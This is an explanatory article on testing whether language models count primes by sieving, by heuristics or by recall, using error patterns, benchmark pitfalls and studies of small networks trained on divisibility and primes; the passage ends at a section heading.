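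Suppose a model immediately answers 50,847,534 when asked for the number of primes up to a billion. The count is correct, but the network could not have sieved that many numbers in one pass. The figure is in published tables, so recall is the obvious explanation. If the model immediately answers 25 for N = 100, its method is much harder to infer. The network is unlikely to have carried out the sieve's 104 crossings one after another, but it could have checked the divisors in parallel, counted a stored list of primes, or recalled the number 25.

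## Choosing test numbers and reading the mistakes

An immediate answer of 25 fits several explanations, but they predict different answers to other questions. A teacher who suspects that a pupil has only memorised the times tables can ask for 7 × 8 and then 7 × 18. For primes, a user can choose values of N that people rarely write about, change the task so that no published answer fits it, and work out beforehand which wrong answers each method would give.

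The conditions should stay the same for every question. Each question should start a new conversation, so that earlier answers can't influence later ones. Tools should be off, and the model should either always or never be allowed to write out its working.

### Famous numbers, obscure numbers and changed rules

The prime counts for 100 and 1,000 appear even in programming exercises. Kattis' *Frumtölutalning* mentions both before setting the task of counting primes for any two given integers. Far fewer pages mention that π(137) = 33.

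For N = 137, a sieve makes 148 crossings, compared with 104 for N = 100 and 1,411 for N = 1,000. For a model that sieves, 137 should therefore be a little harder than 100 and much easier than 1,000. If the model gives 168 for N = 1,000 but can't give 33 for N = 137, it probably recalled the 168. Testing 137 also helps detect a model that crosses out only the multiples of 2, 3, 5 and 7, because it would count 121 as prime and answer 34.

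A tester can also keep the work the same and vary only how common the answer is. *Embers of autoregression* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2024) tested whether models trained to continue internet text do better when the right answer is a common piece of text, even if the task has only one right answer. GPT-4 decoded a simple cipher correctly 51% of the time when the hidden message was a likely sentence, but only 13% of the time when it was an unlikely one. In one of the paper's counting examples, GPT-4 was right when the count was 30 and wrong when it was 29, a much rarer number in ordinary text.

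Those models are now old, but prime counting allows the same comparison, since π(113) = 30 and π(112) = 29. The sieve crosses out numbers 118 times in both cases. If a model often answers 30 to both questions, the frequency of the number is affecting its answer. That wouldn't rule out computation, since GPT-4 still decoded some of the unlikely sentences, which it can't have done just by producing the most probable text.

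One right answer could be luck. Someone who can estimate π(N) to within 2 and picks one of the five candidates at random will be right a fifth of the time. The chance of getting ten unrelated questions right this way is about one in ten million, so correct counts for ten obscure values of N are much stronger evidence against lucky guessing than a correct count for one.

Asking for the count in an interval makes recall even harder. There are 16 primes between 1,000 and 1,100, and the likely wrong answers differ enough to suggest how the model got them. About one number in seven near 1,050 is prime, so an estimate gives 14. Checking only for factors of 2, 3, 5 and 7 gives 24, because eight composites also pass, including 1,003 (17 × 59) and 1,081 (23 × 47).

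Some intervals are especially useful for detecting whether a model is estimating. There are no primes from 1,328 to 1,360, although the average spacing of primes would suggest about five. There are six from 1,480 to 1,500, twice as many as the spacing would suggest. A model could still answer all these questions by recalling two values of π(N) and subtracting, as in π(1,100) − π(1,000) = 184 − 168 = 16. This is less likely, but still possible, when the endpoints aren't round numbers.

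Changing the rule gets around the published tables. A user can ask the model to take the numbers from 2 to 100, cross out the multiples of 3, 5 and 7 only, keep those three primes, and count what is left. The answer is 47, made up of the 24 odd primes and 23 even numbers such as 4, 8 and 22. Wrong answers are revealing here too:

- 25 suggests that the model ignored the change and gave the usual count of primes.
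- 44 suggests that it crossed out 3, 5 and 7 as well as their multiples.
- 48 suggests that it started from 1.

The correct answer doesn't require a sieve, though. Inclusion-exclusion gives 100 − 67 + 12 = 45 numbers not divisible by any of the three primes. Removing 1 and adding back the three primes gives 47.

To test the stepping itself, a tester can tell the model to cross out the later multiples of 2, 3 and 5 as usual, but to count in sevens from 50 instead of 49, crossing out 50, 57, 64 and so on. This leaves 49, 77 and 91 in the list and removes the prime 71, so 27 numbers remain. Knowing which numbers are prime is not enough to get this answer. An answer of 27 is good evidence that the model followed the new instructions, but it doesn't prove that the model counted in sevens, because it could have crossed out the numbers from 50 up that leave a remainder of 1 when divided by 7.

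*Primender Sequence* (2025) tested chatbots on a number sequence whose rule combines being prime with conditions on the digits. Some reached the right conclusions about it with little guidance, while others needed repeated prompting. A task like this shows whether a model can apply an unfamiliar rule to primes, but not how it decides which numbers are prime.

### How the choice of numbers can mislead

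Many tests of models on primes ask whether a given number is prime. This question has only two possible answers, so the mix of numbers in the test can affect the score more than anything the model does. *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on questions such as whether 17,077 is prime. In the first version of the paper, all 500 numbers were prime. GPT-4 labelled 97.6% of them correctly in March and 2.4% in June, according to Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time*.

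Narayanan and Kapoor (2023) argued in Normal Tech's *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* that this did not show a collapse in ability, because the right answer to every question was yes. They tried 500 composites from the same range, each the product of two primes above 30, so that shortcuts such as checking the last digit would not help. The March version of GPT-4 called almost all of these prime, and the June version called almost all of them composite. They concluded that both versions were guessing, and that OpenAI's updates had changed which answer GPT-4 usually guessed.

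Chen and colleagues later added 500 composites to the 500 primes, drawing them at random from the numbers between 1,000 and 20,000. On this balanced set, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 84.0% in March to 51.1% in June, while GPT-3.5's rose from 49.6% to 76.2%. The June version of GPT-4 called 499 of the 500 composites composite, but it also called 488 of the 500 primes composite. It therefore answered "composite" for 98.7% of the numbers, which Chen and colleagues misprinted as 99.7%.

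The March version's 84.0% on the balanced test does not show how its correct answers were split between primes and composites. The June version got 12 of the 500 primes right, or 2.4%, the same as in the first test. If the March version's accuracy on primes was also the same in both tests, it got 488 of the primes and 352 of the composites (about 70%) right.

The crude rule of calling a number prime whenever its last digit is 1, 3, 7 or 9 would do almost as well. Every prime between 1,000 and 20,000 ends in one of these digits, and so do about a third of the composites. On the balanced set, the rule should get all 500 primes and about 337 composites right, for a score of 84%. The difference between 337 and 352 is small enough to be due to chance in which composites Chen and colleagues drew.

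The examples in the paper also fit this rule. The March version correctly rejected 16,450 and 9,175, whose last digits show that they are composite, but wrote that 3 does not divide 4,323, which is 3 × 1,441. These examples don't prove that GPT-4 used the last digit, but they do mean that a score of 84% is no evidence of trial division. The rule also explains how the March version could do fairly well on randomly chosen composites and very badly on Narayanan and Kapoor's, whose last digits never reveal a factor.

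The same calculation works for other rules and other test sets. Of the whole numbers from 1 to 10,000, 1,229 are prime, so a model that calls every one of them "not prime" is right 87.7% of the time. A rule that checks only for divisibility by 2, 3, 5 and 7 wrongly calls 1,059 of the 8,770 composites in that range prime, or 12%, because they have none of those factors. On a set that is half primes and half random composites from that range, the rule is right on every prime and about 88% of the composites, so it scores about 94%. On the slightly larger numbers that Chen and colleagues used, it would score about 93%.

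The table gives each rule's expected score on four sets of numbers. The scores are calculated from the rules, not measured on a model.

| Rule | Every number from 1 to 10,000 | Chen and colleagues' 500 primes | Their balanced set | Narayanan and Kapoor's 500 composites |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always answer "prime" | 12.3% | 100% | 50% | 0% |
| Always answer "not prime" | 87.7% | 0% | 50% | 100% |
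| Check the last digit | 72.3% | 100% | 84% | 0% |
| Check 2, 3, 5 and 7 | 89.4% | 100% | 93% | 0% |
| Check every prime up to the square root | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Only the complete method scores well on every kind of number. A good test set therefore needs equal numbers of primes and composites, and many of the composites should have no small prime factors. It also helps to report the scores for primes and composites separately, because an average of 50% could come from random guessing or from giving the same answer every time.

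Questions with a number for an answer have a similar weakness if a few answers are much more common than the rest. Chen and colleagues also asked how many "happy numbers" there are in a short interval. A number is happy if repeatedly replacing it with the sum of the squares of its digits eventually gives 1. For example, 13 leads to 1 + 9 = 10 and then to 1. The intervals contained only 6 to 10 numbers, and none had more than four happy ones. GPT-4's accuracy was 83.6% in March. In June it nearly always answered 0 or 1, and it was still right 35.2% of the time. Anyone who tests a model on primes in short intervals should first work out how often the most common answer would be right.

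The wording of the question matters too. Chen and colleagues had asked for step-by-step working. The March version of GPT-4 wrote 638 characters on average in reply to the prime questions, and the June version wrote about four, just enough for a yes or no. When they left out the request for working, the March version scored only 59.6%. Narayanan and Kapoor distinguished between a model's capability and its behaviour, since a model may be able to do something and still not do it in reply to a particular prompt. A failed test is therefore better evidence of what a model did than of what it can do.

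### What each method would get wrong

Wrong counts can be better evidence of the method than correct ones. Every figure in the next table is a prediction from the definition of the method or slip, not a measured result. The sieves start crossing out each prime's multiples at that prime's square.

| Method or slip | Count for N = 100 | Count for N = 200 | What goes wrong at 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
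| Correct sieve | 25 | 46 | Nothing |
| Counting 1 as prime | 26 | 47 | 1 is extra |
| Taking 91 for a prime | 26 | 47 | 91 is extra |
| Sieve that forgets 7 | 28 | 52 | 49, 77 and 91 survive |
| Last digit and digit sum | 28 | 56 | 49, 77 and 91 get through |
| Sieve that always stops at 7 | 25 | 50 | Nothing |
| Last digit only | 41 | 81 | 16 composites get through, from 9 to 99 |
| Legendre's sum without the final adjustment | 22 | 41 | 1 is in and 2, 3, 5 and 7 are out |
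| N / ln N | 22 | 38 | The estimate is low |
| N / (ln N − 1) | 28 | 47 | The estimate is high |

At N = 100, an answer of 28 could come from a faulty sieve, a pair of rules about digits, or a formula that doesn't involve individual numbers. Asking about N = 200 as well distinguishes the three, because the faulty sieve gives 52, the digit rules give 56 and the formula gives 47. It also reveals a sieve that always stops after removing multiples of 7. That sieve gives the right count at 100, but its count at 200 is four too high because it doesn't remove 121, 143, 169 and 187.

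No second value of N will distinguish every pair of mistakes. For example, counting 1 as prime and counting 91 as prime both add exactly one to the count for every N from 91 up. The user can instead ask for N = 50, where only the first mistake has any effect, or ask for the list of primes. A list shows which numbers the model got wrong, and those numbers may share a factor. If the list includes 49, 77, 91 and 119, the model has mishandled multiples of 7. A correct list is weaker evidence, because the primes up to 100 are as easy to find online as the count.

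Recall also produces typical mistakes. A model that has stored only the famous counts may give one of them for a nearby number, such as 25 (the count for 100) when N = 137, or 168 (the count for 1,000) when N = 1,037, where the correct count is 174. An occasional slip in a procedure is much more likely to make the answer wrong by one or two than to produce exactly the count for a round number.

### Mistakes that models actually make

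Researchers have studied models' mistakes in ordinary arithmetic more closely than their mistakes in counting primes. Trial division depends on remainders, and in an informal experiment in 2025, a user asked OpenAI's GPT-4.1 for the remainder when each number from 970 to 1,025 is divided by 57, telling it to reply with the number only. For 1,025, the model gave a 53% probability to 59 and a 46% probability to 58. The correct answer is 56, because 1,025 is one less than 18 × 57. Both 58 and 59 are impossible, because a remainder on division by 57 can't be more than 56.

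The pattern of answers is more informative than the single mistake. GPT-4.1's favoured answer was usually right or within 3 of the right one, and it did better at the lower end of the range. Neither a table of stored remainders nor exact division by 57 would give 59. The answers look more like estimates that weren't limited to the possible remainders, 0 to 56. Such estimates would be useless for finding primes, since a number is a multiple of 57 only if the remainder is exactly 0, and an error of 1 would make a multiple look like a non-multiple.

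Other mistakes are far from the right answer in value but share most of its digits. Levy and Geva (2025), in *Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10*, tested Meta's Llama 3 8B on 5,000 sums of seven numbers each. Most of its wrong answers were off by an exact multiple of 10 or 100. For sums of four to eight numbers, about 80% of the wrong answers had a single wrong digit, often not the last one. In their example, the correct total is 833, and wrong answers such as 633 or 823 are more likely than 831 or 834.

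Levy and Geva also asked the model which of two numbers was larger, using pairs that differed in one digit. It was wrong on 6% of the pairs that differed in the units, 3% of those that differed in the tens and 8% of those that differed in the hundreds. If the model had been comparing rough sizes, it should have made the fewest errors on pairs that differed in the hundreds. Levy and Geva took the errors as a sign that the model handles numbers digit by digit, and then looked for evidence of this inside the network.

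Their sums also show that a model can be computing its answers even when many of them are wrong. Llama 3 8B added seven two-digit numbers correctly about half the time. There are around 10¹⁴ such sums, far more than its training data could contain, so it can't have memorised the answers.

The same distinction could help with prime counts. If a model answers 32 or 34 for N = 137, it may have missed a prime or included a composite. If it answers 23 or 43, only the tens digit is wrong, and the cause may be how the model adds or writes numbers. This is an analogy with addition, and nobody seems to have tested it on primes.

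A model may also give a false answer because part of the question is strongly associated with that answer. Sun, Gai and colleagues studied this in *Why and How LLMs Hallucinate* (2025), mainly with questions about people and facts. For example, when they added a sentence about *The Lion King* to a prompt about a singer, the model OLMo 7B became more likely to name Elton John, who wrote songs for the film. To find such triggers, they put parts of a prompt into many contexts and measured how often the same false answer came back.

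A user could try this with a number such as 10,463, which is prime, so any pair of smaller factors a model gives for it is wrong. The user can then put 10,463, or only its last three digits, into other questions about factors. If the same false factors keep appearing, the digits are probably triggering them. If they don't, it becomes more plausible that the model tried to divide and made a mistake.

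### New problems and long procedures

Researchers don't appear to have published scores for current models on counting primes without tools. The nearest evidence comes from tests that generate new problems, so that no model can have seen the exact questions. *REASONING GYM* (2025) is a library of more than 100 kinds of task, with programs that generate problems and check answers. In *BEYONDBENCH*, Srivastava, Hussain and colleagues (2025) tested 101 models on 44 kinds of task, each with more than 10¹⁵ possible problems.

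The middle level of BeyondBench includes 11 kinds of sequence based on primes and other number theory. GPT-4.1 scored 73.1% on that level, and GPT-5 scored 81.7% with tools. Without tools, GPT-5's accuracy across the whole benchmark fell by 16.81%. Neither model's score is for primes alone, and both models are more than a year old.

Srivastava and colleagues say that their method guards against models memorising exact problems. They count learning a general strategy from similar problems as genuine algorithmic learning, which is what they want to measure. This leaves two gaps for someone who wants to know whether a model used the sieve.

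Correct answers to new questions can count strongly against recall without being evidence for the sieve in particular, because a heuristic applies to new numbers as readily as to old ones. Someone who checks only for divisibility by 2, 3, 5 and 7 can judge numbers they have never seen, and on a random mixture will usually be right. New questions may not rule out recall either, since a huge number of them may need only a small number of stored facts. There are about five billion intervals with both ends between 1 and 100,000, but a table with 100,000 values of π(N), the number of primes up to N, would answer all of them with one subtraction each.

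The length of a model's written working may not show which algorithm it used. A written sieve should get more than ten times longer between N = 100 and N = 1,000. In *LLM Complexity*, Wu, Yuan and colleagues (2026) gave five models twelve other standard computing problems, with no tools allowed, and compared the length of the answers with the number of steps that the usual algorithms need in the worst case. The two were almost unrelated, with rank correlations between 0.008 and 0.213, where 1 would mean that both measures ranked the problems in the same order.

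The models needed a lot of text to sort a list, which is easy for an ordinary program, because they had to write out the whole list. They needed much less to find three or four numbers with a suitable total, which Wu and colleagues attribute to heuristics that let the models try a few promising combinations and skip the rest. So an answer about primes may be long only because it includes a long list. But if an answer is too short to contain all the crossings-out, the model did not write out the full sieve.

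A wrong answer doesn't rule out the right method. *Reasoning about Reasoning* (2026) gives an example from GPT-5.2 with its hidden reasoning switched off. The model had to decide whether a list of 25 bits contained more 1s than 0s. In one reply it wrote that it had counted 13 ones, leaving 12 zeros, and concluded that there were more 1s. The plan was sound and the conclusion followed from the figures, but the count was wrong. There are also 25 primes up to 100, so a model could cross out all the right numbers and then miscount the primes that remain.

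Stanford researchers Dai and Fan studied this last step alone in *Counting as a Minimal Probe of Language Model Reliability* (May 2026). They gave more than 100 model variants a row of identical items, such as "a, a, a", and asked how many there were. They lengthened the rows until each model could no longer count reliably. Every model reached that point far below the maximum text length its developer advertised.

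The models counted exactly up to a certain length and then suddenly gave answers that were far off, often round numbers such as 500 or 1,000. Google's Gemma 3 27B made its first mistake at 27 items, then kept answering 60 and later 100. Changing the repeated letter or the punctuation between the letters moved the limit for several models. Versions that reasoned before answering often used several times as many tokens, with little or no improvement.

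Dai and Fan conclude that the models count by running through a limited supply of internal states, like someone counting on their fingers, rather than by applying a general rule. The sudden change from exact answers to round numbers supports this better than a low score would, because a model that repeatedly adds 1 and sometimes slips should make small errors more often than large ones. These limits may not carry over to prime counting, though. It is unusually hard to keep one's place in a row of identical letters, while a list of primes has a different number at every position, and a model that writes out the list can number the entries as it goes.

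A user can ask for the surviving numbers and count them without the model's help, so that the test doesn't depend on the model's counting. Asking the same question in several separate conversations also helps. A model that follows a faulty rule should make the same mistake each time, such as including 121 and 143. If the model follows a sound rule carelessly, its mistakes should vary between attempts, and it should do better when N is small.

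## What small networks trained on divisibility and primes learned

Outsiders rarely know what a commercial language model read in training, so they can seldom trace a wrong count to a single cause. Researchers avoid this problem by training small networks only on arithmetic. They choose every example, know every right answer and can test the network on hundreds of thousands of questions. In a few cases they have found a rule that predicts nearly every answer the network gives, including the wrong ones. Nobody appears to have done this for π(N), but there are studies of closely related tasks involving common divisors, repeated prime factors and labelling numbers as prime.

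### A list of divisors that grows

Charton (2023), in *Learning the Greatest Common Divisor*, trained small transformers to find the largest number that divides two given numbers, such as 40 for 160 and 120. The inputs ran up to a million, and the networks had to answer without writing out intermediate steps. Some networks read the numbers in base 10, and others in base 2, 30 or 420. There are 10¹² possible pairs, so hardly any test question could have appeared in training, and memorised answers can't explain the results.

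The base-10 network gave the correct greatest common divisor for 84.7% of random pairs. But 61% of such pairs have no common divisor except 1, so a network that always output 1 would score 61%. Charton therefore ran a second test with equally many pairs for each greatest common divisor from 1 to 100. The same network was right for only 13 of the 100 values: 1, 2, 4, 5, 8, 10, 16, 20, 25, 40, 50, 80 and 100.

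Those 13 numbers also predict the wrong answers. For almost every pair, the network gives the largest number on the list that divides both inputs. It gives 5 when the true answer is 15, 4 when it is 36, and 1 when it is 7. Every number on the list is a product of 2s and 5s, the prime factors of 10, so the last few digits of an input are enough to test whether a number on the list divides it. Networks in other bases had different lists. In base 31, which is prime, the list up to 100 contained only 1 and 31. In base 420, which is 2 × 2 × 3 × 5 × 7, it had 38 entries.

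The lists grew in sudden steps during training. A base-30 network's list began with 17 values, then gained 25 along with 50, 75 and 100, later 8 with 24, 40 and 72, and finally 27 with 54. In large bases, the lists eventually included primes that don't divide the base. A base-1000 network made no visible progress for about a hundred rounds of training, then its accuracy on pairs whose answer is 3 rose from 0.2% to 93% within five rounds.

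Charton got much longer lists by changing only the training examples.

| Training examples | Values right in base 10, out of 100 | Best in any base |
|---|---|---|
| Every pair up to a million equally likely | 13 | 38 |
| As many one-digit inputs as six-digit inputs | 48 | 73 |
| The same, with large common divisors made more frequent | 65 | 91 |

In the first kind of training, 90% of the inputs were above 100,000, and easy pairs such as 6 and 9 almost never came up. The second kind included many easy pairs. The nine values missing from the best result are the primes from 59 to 97.

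When all the common divisors were equally frequent in training, a base-10 network still sorted pairs into the same groups, but its answer for each group kept changing. For pairs with no common factor of 2 or 5, it answered 1 in one round of training and 73 two rounds later. Its accuracy on random pairs fell from 81% to 4%.

*Learning Modular Exponentiation with Transformers* (2025) describes similar behavior in networks that find remainders of powers. Accuracy for divisions by 23, 46, 69 and 92 rose to 100% together. One network answered 19 to all 10,012 test questions whose correct answer was 91, but many of these questions were duplicates. In a larger sample without duplicates, the most common wrong answer was 1.

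Charton concludes that the networks "learn a sieve algorithm", unrelated to Euclid's classical method for common divisors. They resemble a sieve in the order in which they learn divisors during training. Once a network has learned 2 and its multiples, the next new divisor is likely to be a prime, and it splits every existing group in two. When answering a question, however, the trained network behaves as if it were testing two numbers against a fixed list of divisors, which is closer to trial division. It has no range of candidates to mark and doesn't need to step from one multiple to the next.

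Charton's results are strong evidence against Euclid's method, which would give 7 for a pair whose greatest common divisor is 7. They are weaker evidence for any particular internal procedure, because any mechanism that sorts pairs in the same way would fit the rule. Charton examined only inputs and outputs, whereas other researchers have read the weights of networks trained on modular addition.

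### Right steps, wrong stopping point

A sieve has to repeat its crossing-out for more primes as N grows. Charton and Narayanan (2025), in *Transformers know more than they can tell*, studied a task with the same difficulty. It has two loops, and the number of repetitions in each depends on the starting number, which is odd. The first loop replaces each odd number n with (3n + 1)/2 until the result is even, and the second halves that result until it is odd. Starting from 7, the first loop gives 11, 17 and 26, and the second gives 13. Starting from 53, the first gives 80, and the second gives 40, 20, 10 and 5.

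The networks scored between 25% and 99.7%, depending on the base. All of them learned the inputs in groups, where every input in a group needed the same number of repetitions of the first loop and the same number of the second. In over 90% of failures, the arithmetic was right but the number of repetitions was wrong. The base-27 network could do at most three halvings after a single first step, so for 53 it would stop one halving short and answer 10 instead of 5. Even the base-24 network, which scored 99.7%, was never right when the first loop had to run eleven times or more. Training on more of the long cases generally didn't help, and it made the odd-base networks fail almost completely.

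If a network with this weakness learned to sieve, it might cross out multiples correctly but always stop at the same prime, like the rule that always stops at 7. Charton and Narayanan didn't study primes, so this is an analogy, but it is a good reason to test values of N just above the squares of primes.

### Predicting an answer without computing it

Lowry-Duda (2025), in *Studying Number Theory with Deep Learning*, trained transformers on the Möbius function μ(n), which supplies the plus and minus signs in Legendre's sum. If any prime divides n more than once, μ(n) is 0. Otherwise n is called squarefree, and μ(n) is +1 if n has an even number of prime factors and −1 if it has an odd number. For example, 30 is squarefree, but 12 = 2 × 2 × 3 isn't. Lowry-Duda also trained networks on the simpler question of whether n is squarefree.

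A network can correctly answer whether n is squarefree about 96.7% of the time by checking whether small squares such as 4, 9 and 25 divide n, and answering "squarefree" if none does. Up to 100, checking just those three squares gives the wrong answer only for 49 and 98. Lowry-Duda paraphrases the mathematician Jordan Ellenberg's view that further training would probably bring nearly 100% accuracy and "nearly 0% understanding".

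To block this shortcut, Lowry-Duda replaced the digits of n with the remainders from dividing n by each of the first 100 primes, 2 to 541. For 25, the list begins 1, 1, 0, because 25 leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 2 or 3, and 0 when divided by 5. Together the remainders identify every number in the range he used, up to 10¹³, but none of them shows directly whether 4 divides n.

The networks correctly predicted whether a number was squarefree 70.64% of the time, compared with 60.79% for always answering "squarefree". When predicting μ(n) itself, they could not distinguish +1 from −1, and all their success came from detecting zeros.

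One possible explanation was that the networks were reconstructing n from its remainders, which the Chinese remainder theorem makes possible in principle. Lowry-Duda trained more networks to test this idea, and each result counted against it:

- Given the remainders for the first 10 primes, a network completely failed to produce n.
- With the first 100 primes, it did no better than chance at telling whether n was in the lower half of the range, and it did poorly at finding the remainder on division by 4.
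- Without the remainder for 3, it could not work out that remainder from the others.
- Given the second hundred primes, from 547 to 1,223, it did no better than chance at recognising squarefree numbers.

The last failure suggested that the small primes mattered most. Lowry-Duda then trained a network on only the remainders from division by 2 and 3, and it scored 70.1%.

Answering "squarefree" for odd numbers and "not squarefree" for even ones is right 70.26% of the time. Up to 100, it is right for 71 numbers. Every even squarefree number is twice an odd squarefree number, so there are as many even ones up to N as odd ones up to N/2, which is about half as many as the odd ones up to N. Since 60.79% of all numbers are squarefree, about 40.5% are odd and squarefree, and 20.3% are even and squarefree. Half of all numbers are odd, so about 81% of odd numbers and 41% of even numbers are squarefree.

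Knowing whether 3 divides n changes the odds that n is squarefree, but never which guess is better. An odd multiple of 3 still has a 61% chance of being squarefree. Lowry-Duda calculates that using divisibility by the first 25 primes raises the score only to 70.34%. Guessing only from whether n is even therefore achieves nearly all of the best network's ten-point lead over the baseline.

Lowry-Duda describes this as the difference between predicting a function and computing it. Mathematicians he discussed the results with kept looking for an algorithm that would compute μ(n) from the remainders, but the training had rewarded only good predictions. He uses "compute" more narrowly than people do when they contrast computing with recall. Checking whether a number is even takes a little computation, but it doesn't settle whether the number is squarefree. A rule that treats odd numbers as squarefree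 and even numbers as not squarefree wrongly accepts 9 and rejects 6, however carefully one applies it. Anyone who estimates π(N) from a formula is predicting in the same sense, even if the estimate rounds to the right count.

### What the Möbius theorem proves

Pozdnyakov (2026), in *On (Not) Learning the Möbius Function*, proved that fully connected networks trained by gradient descent from random weights fail to learn the signs of μ(n) when the numbers are long enough. As the numbers get longer, the probability that the trained network does noticeably better than one that always outputs 0 shrinks towards zero. In a fully connected network, every unit in one layer feeds every unit in the next, and the theorem allows any number of layers and units. Gradient descent repeatedly adjusts the weights in the direction that reduces the average error.

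The theorem depends on three assumptions:

1. The network receives n either as remainders for many primes or as digits in a prime base, with each remainder or digit given as a point on a circle.
2. Each training step includes some random noise, and a cap limits the size of the gradient.
3. The number of steps and the precision of the gradient grow no faster than a fixed power of the number of remainders or digits.

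Gradient descent learns from correlations between the right answers and patterns in the input. In these encodings, μ(n) has almost no correlation with the relevant patterns, so noise overwhelms any signal. For remainders, Pozdnyakov takes the key fact from a theorem that Davenport proved in 1937. The result is consistent with Lowry-Duda's experiments because it allows a network to learn which numbers are squarefree, but not the sign of μ(n) for those numbers.

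It doesn't strictly apply to those experiments, because Lowry-Duda used transformers. It also doesn't cover decimal digits, because 10 isn't prime, or encodings that a network learns for itself, as language models do. Pozdnyakov acknowledges that the assumptions are easy to break, but still conjectures that no method will learn μ(n) in a meaningful way.

The theorem also limits only what training will find, not what a network could do with the right weights. It is about μ(n) rather than primes, and being prime correlates strongly with simple patterns, such as the last digit. Legendre's sum for N = 100 needs μ only for the 16 divisors of 210, and these values are easy to find from the factorization 210 = 2 × 3 × 5 × 7. The theorem therefore doesn't prove that a language model can't count primes.

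### A classifier that supposedly did not sieve

Lee and Kim (2024), in *Exploring Prime Number Classification*, asked whether their network used the Sieve of Eratosthenes. They trained it to label numbers up to a million as prime or not, and tested it on numbers from one million to three million. It correctly labelled 99.94% of the primes and 79.04% of the other numbers.

To find out whether the network was sieving, Lee and Kim trained a version only on numbers up to 100,000. A sieve needs the primes up to 316 for that range and up to 1,732 for numbers up to three million. They reasoned that a network imitating the sieve would do badly on the larger numbers, because its training had not covered the prime factors in between. The new version did only slightly worse than the original. Leaving out the numbers below 10,000 also made little difference. They concluded that the network used another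 method and suggested that it might recognise "underlying mathematical properties".

The reported figures support a much simpler explanation. Only 6.9% of the numbers from one million to three million are prime, and the network's precision was 27%, so nearly three out of four numbers it labeled prime were not. The table compares the network with two rules, whose scores were calculated for the same range.

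| | Lee and Kim's network | "Prime" unless 2, 3 or 5 divides the number | Always "not prime" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Primes recognised (recall) | 99.94% | 100% | 0% |
| Other numbers recognised | 79.04% | 78.8% | 100% |
| "Prime" answers that are right (precision) | 27.04% | 25.9% | no such answers |
| Overall accuracy | 80.55% | 80.2% | 93.1% |

Lee and Kim's encoding of the numbers makes the middle rule very easy to learn. They represented each number as a single mark in a 150 × 150 × 150 grid. The mark's position along the last side is the number's remainder on division by 150, and since 150 = 2 × 3 × 5 × 5, that position alone shows whether 2, 3 or 5 divides the number. Only 40 of the 150 positions can contain a prime greater than 5, and they are the same 40 throughout the range. A network that learned them from numbers up to 100,000 could use them just as well at three million, which would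 explain why changing the training range had so little effect.

The rule would accept about 61% of the products of two primes in the test range, but Lee and Kim report that their network accepted 71%, so the network may have learned something slightly different.

Lee and Kim are probably right that the network didn't sieve, but their argument doesn't show it. Numbers up to 100,000 include multiples of larger primes, such as 634 = 2 × 317. More importantly, a sieve that knew only the primes up to 316 would still reject about 97% of the composites between one and three million, so they shouldn't have expected a dramatic failure. Better evidence is that the network rejected only 79%, fewer than the 83% that testing divisibility by 2, 3, 5 and 7 would reject.

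The high recall also results partly from the training settings. The network identified no primes when Lee and Kim weighted mistakes on primes three times as heavily as mistakes on other numbers, but it identified nearly all of them when the weight was seven times or more.

In *Neural Prime Sieves*, Kakkar (2026) makes the bolder claim that networks "independently approximate prime sieve theory". The networks had to sort known primes into families, such as twin primes, which have another prime two away, and isolated primes, which don't. But much of the sieving was already done in the inputs, which included each prime's remainders when divided by 6, 30, 210 and 2,310. For example, if a prime p leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 6, then p + 2 is divisible by 3 and can't be prime.

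Kakkar also emphasises that recall for isolated primes rose from 80.9% to 98.4% on much larger numbers, and interprets this as a real improvement. Over the same range, however, recall for twin primes fell from 94.3% to 52.7%, and the average of the two fell from 87.6% to 75.6%. Every prime is either twin or isolated, so the network may simply have shifted towards answering "isolated", much as GPT-4 had shifted from "prime" to "composite".

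Kolpakov and Rocke (2024), in *Machine Learning of the Prime Distribution*, gave a decision-tree program no such hints, only the binary digits of each number. Kakkar reports that it found just 2.2% of the primes among numbers of up to 24 bits. Kolpakov and Rocke argue that the primes resemble a random sequence too closely for such a program to learn. The rarity of primes may also explain the result. Only 6.4% of these numbers are prime, and even a number that no prime up to 47 divides is more likely to be composite than prime. A program trained for accuracy could therefore learn to check all those divisors and still score highest by answering "not prime" every time.

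Breccia, Gerace and colleagues (2025) also note, in *Testing Transformer Learnability on the Arithmetic Sequence of Rooted Trees*, that in earlier work on such functions, including Lee and Kim's, high accuracy often came only when the input already contained structured information, such as remainders or sparse encodings.

### From small networks to language models

None of these networks was trained on text that says there are 25 primes up to 100 or describes the sieve, and none could write out intermediate steps. A language model has more ways to reach a correct count, so results from the small networks can't show which one it uses. They do show that training can produce an unintended, partial rule that scores well on an ordinary test.

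Making a network larger may not prevent this. In base 30, Charton's smallest network, with under 300,000 adjustable weights, scored 93.3%, and one with 714 million scored 93.4%. Today's language models are far larger, so the comparison is only suggestive.

Zhao, Uppaal and colleagues (2026) provide more direct evidence in *Shattered Compositionality*. They trained transformers on arithmetic and found that the networks often learned the component skills in reverse order or all at once, rather than in the order a person would. They attribute this to the networks matching correlations in the training data instead of following a procedure. They found similar behaviour in modern language models, and neither larger models nor training on written steps removed it. These results concern arithmetic, though, and a model could handle primes differently.

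The findings about mistakes may apply less well to language models. Charton and Narayanan contrast the orderly errors of their networks with the hallucinations of language models. A language model may recall one answer, estimate the next and produce a third by association, so a single rule is unlikely to predict all its mistakes.

Reading up to three digits as one token is a little like using base 1000, and Charton's base-1000 network learned divisors made of 2s and 5s first, then 3. If a language model that reads numbers this way has learned divisibility similarly, it should reject multiples of 3 as primes more reliably than multiples of 7 or 13. A user could test this on four-digit composites that end in 1, 3, 7 or 9, by comparing the model's accuracy on those whose smallest prime factor is 3 with its accuracy on those whose smallest is 7 or 13.

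## How language models do arithmetic inside

A wrong count can narrow down the methods a model might have used, but several usually remain. If a model's weights are public, researchers can also examine the internal computation that produces its answer. So far they have mostly studied arithmetic with numbers below 1,000, in models that answer immediately. The same techniques would work on questions about primes, and the same disagreement would arise over what counts as an algorithm.

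### Probes, patching and ablation

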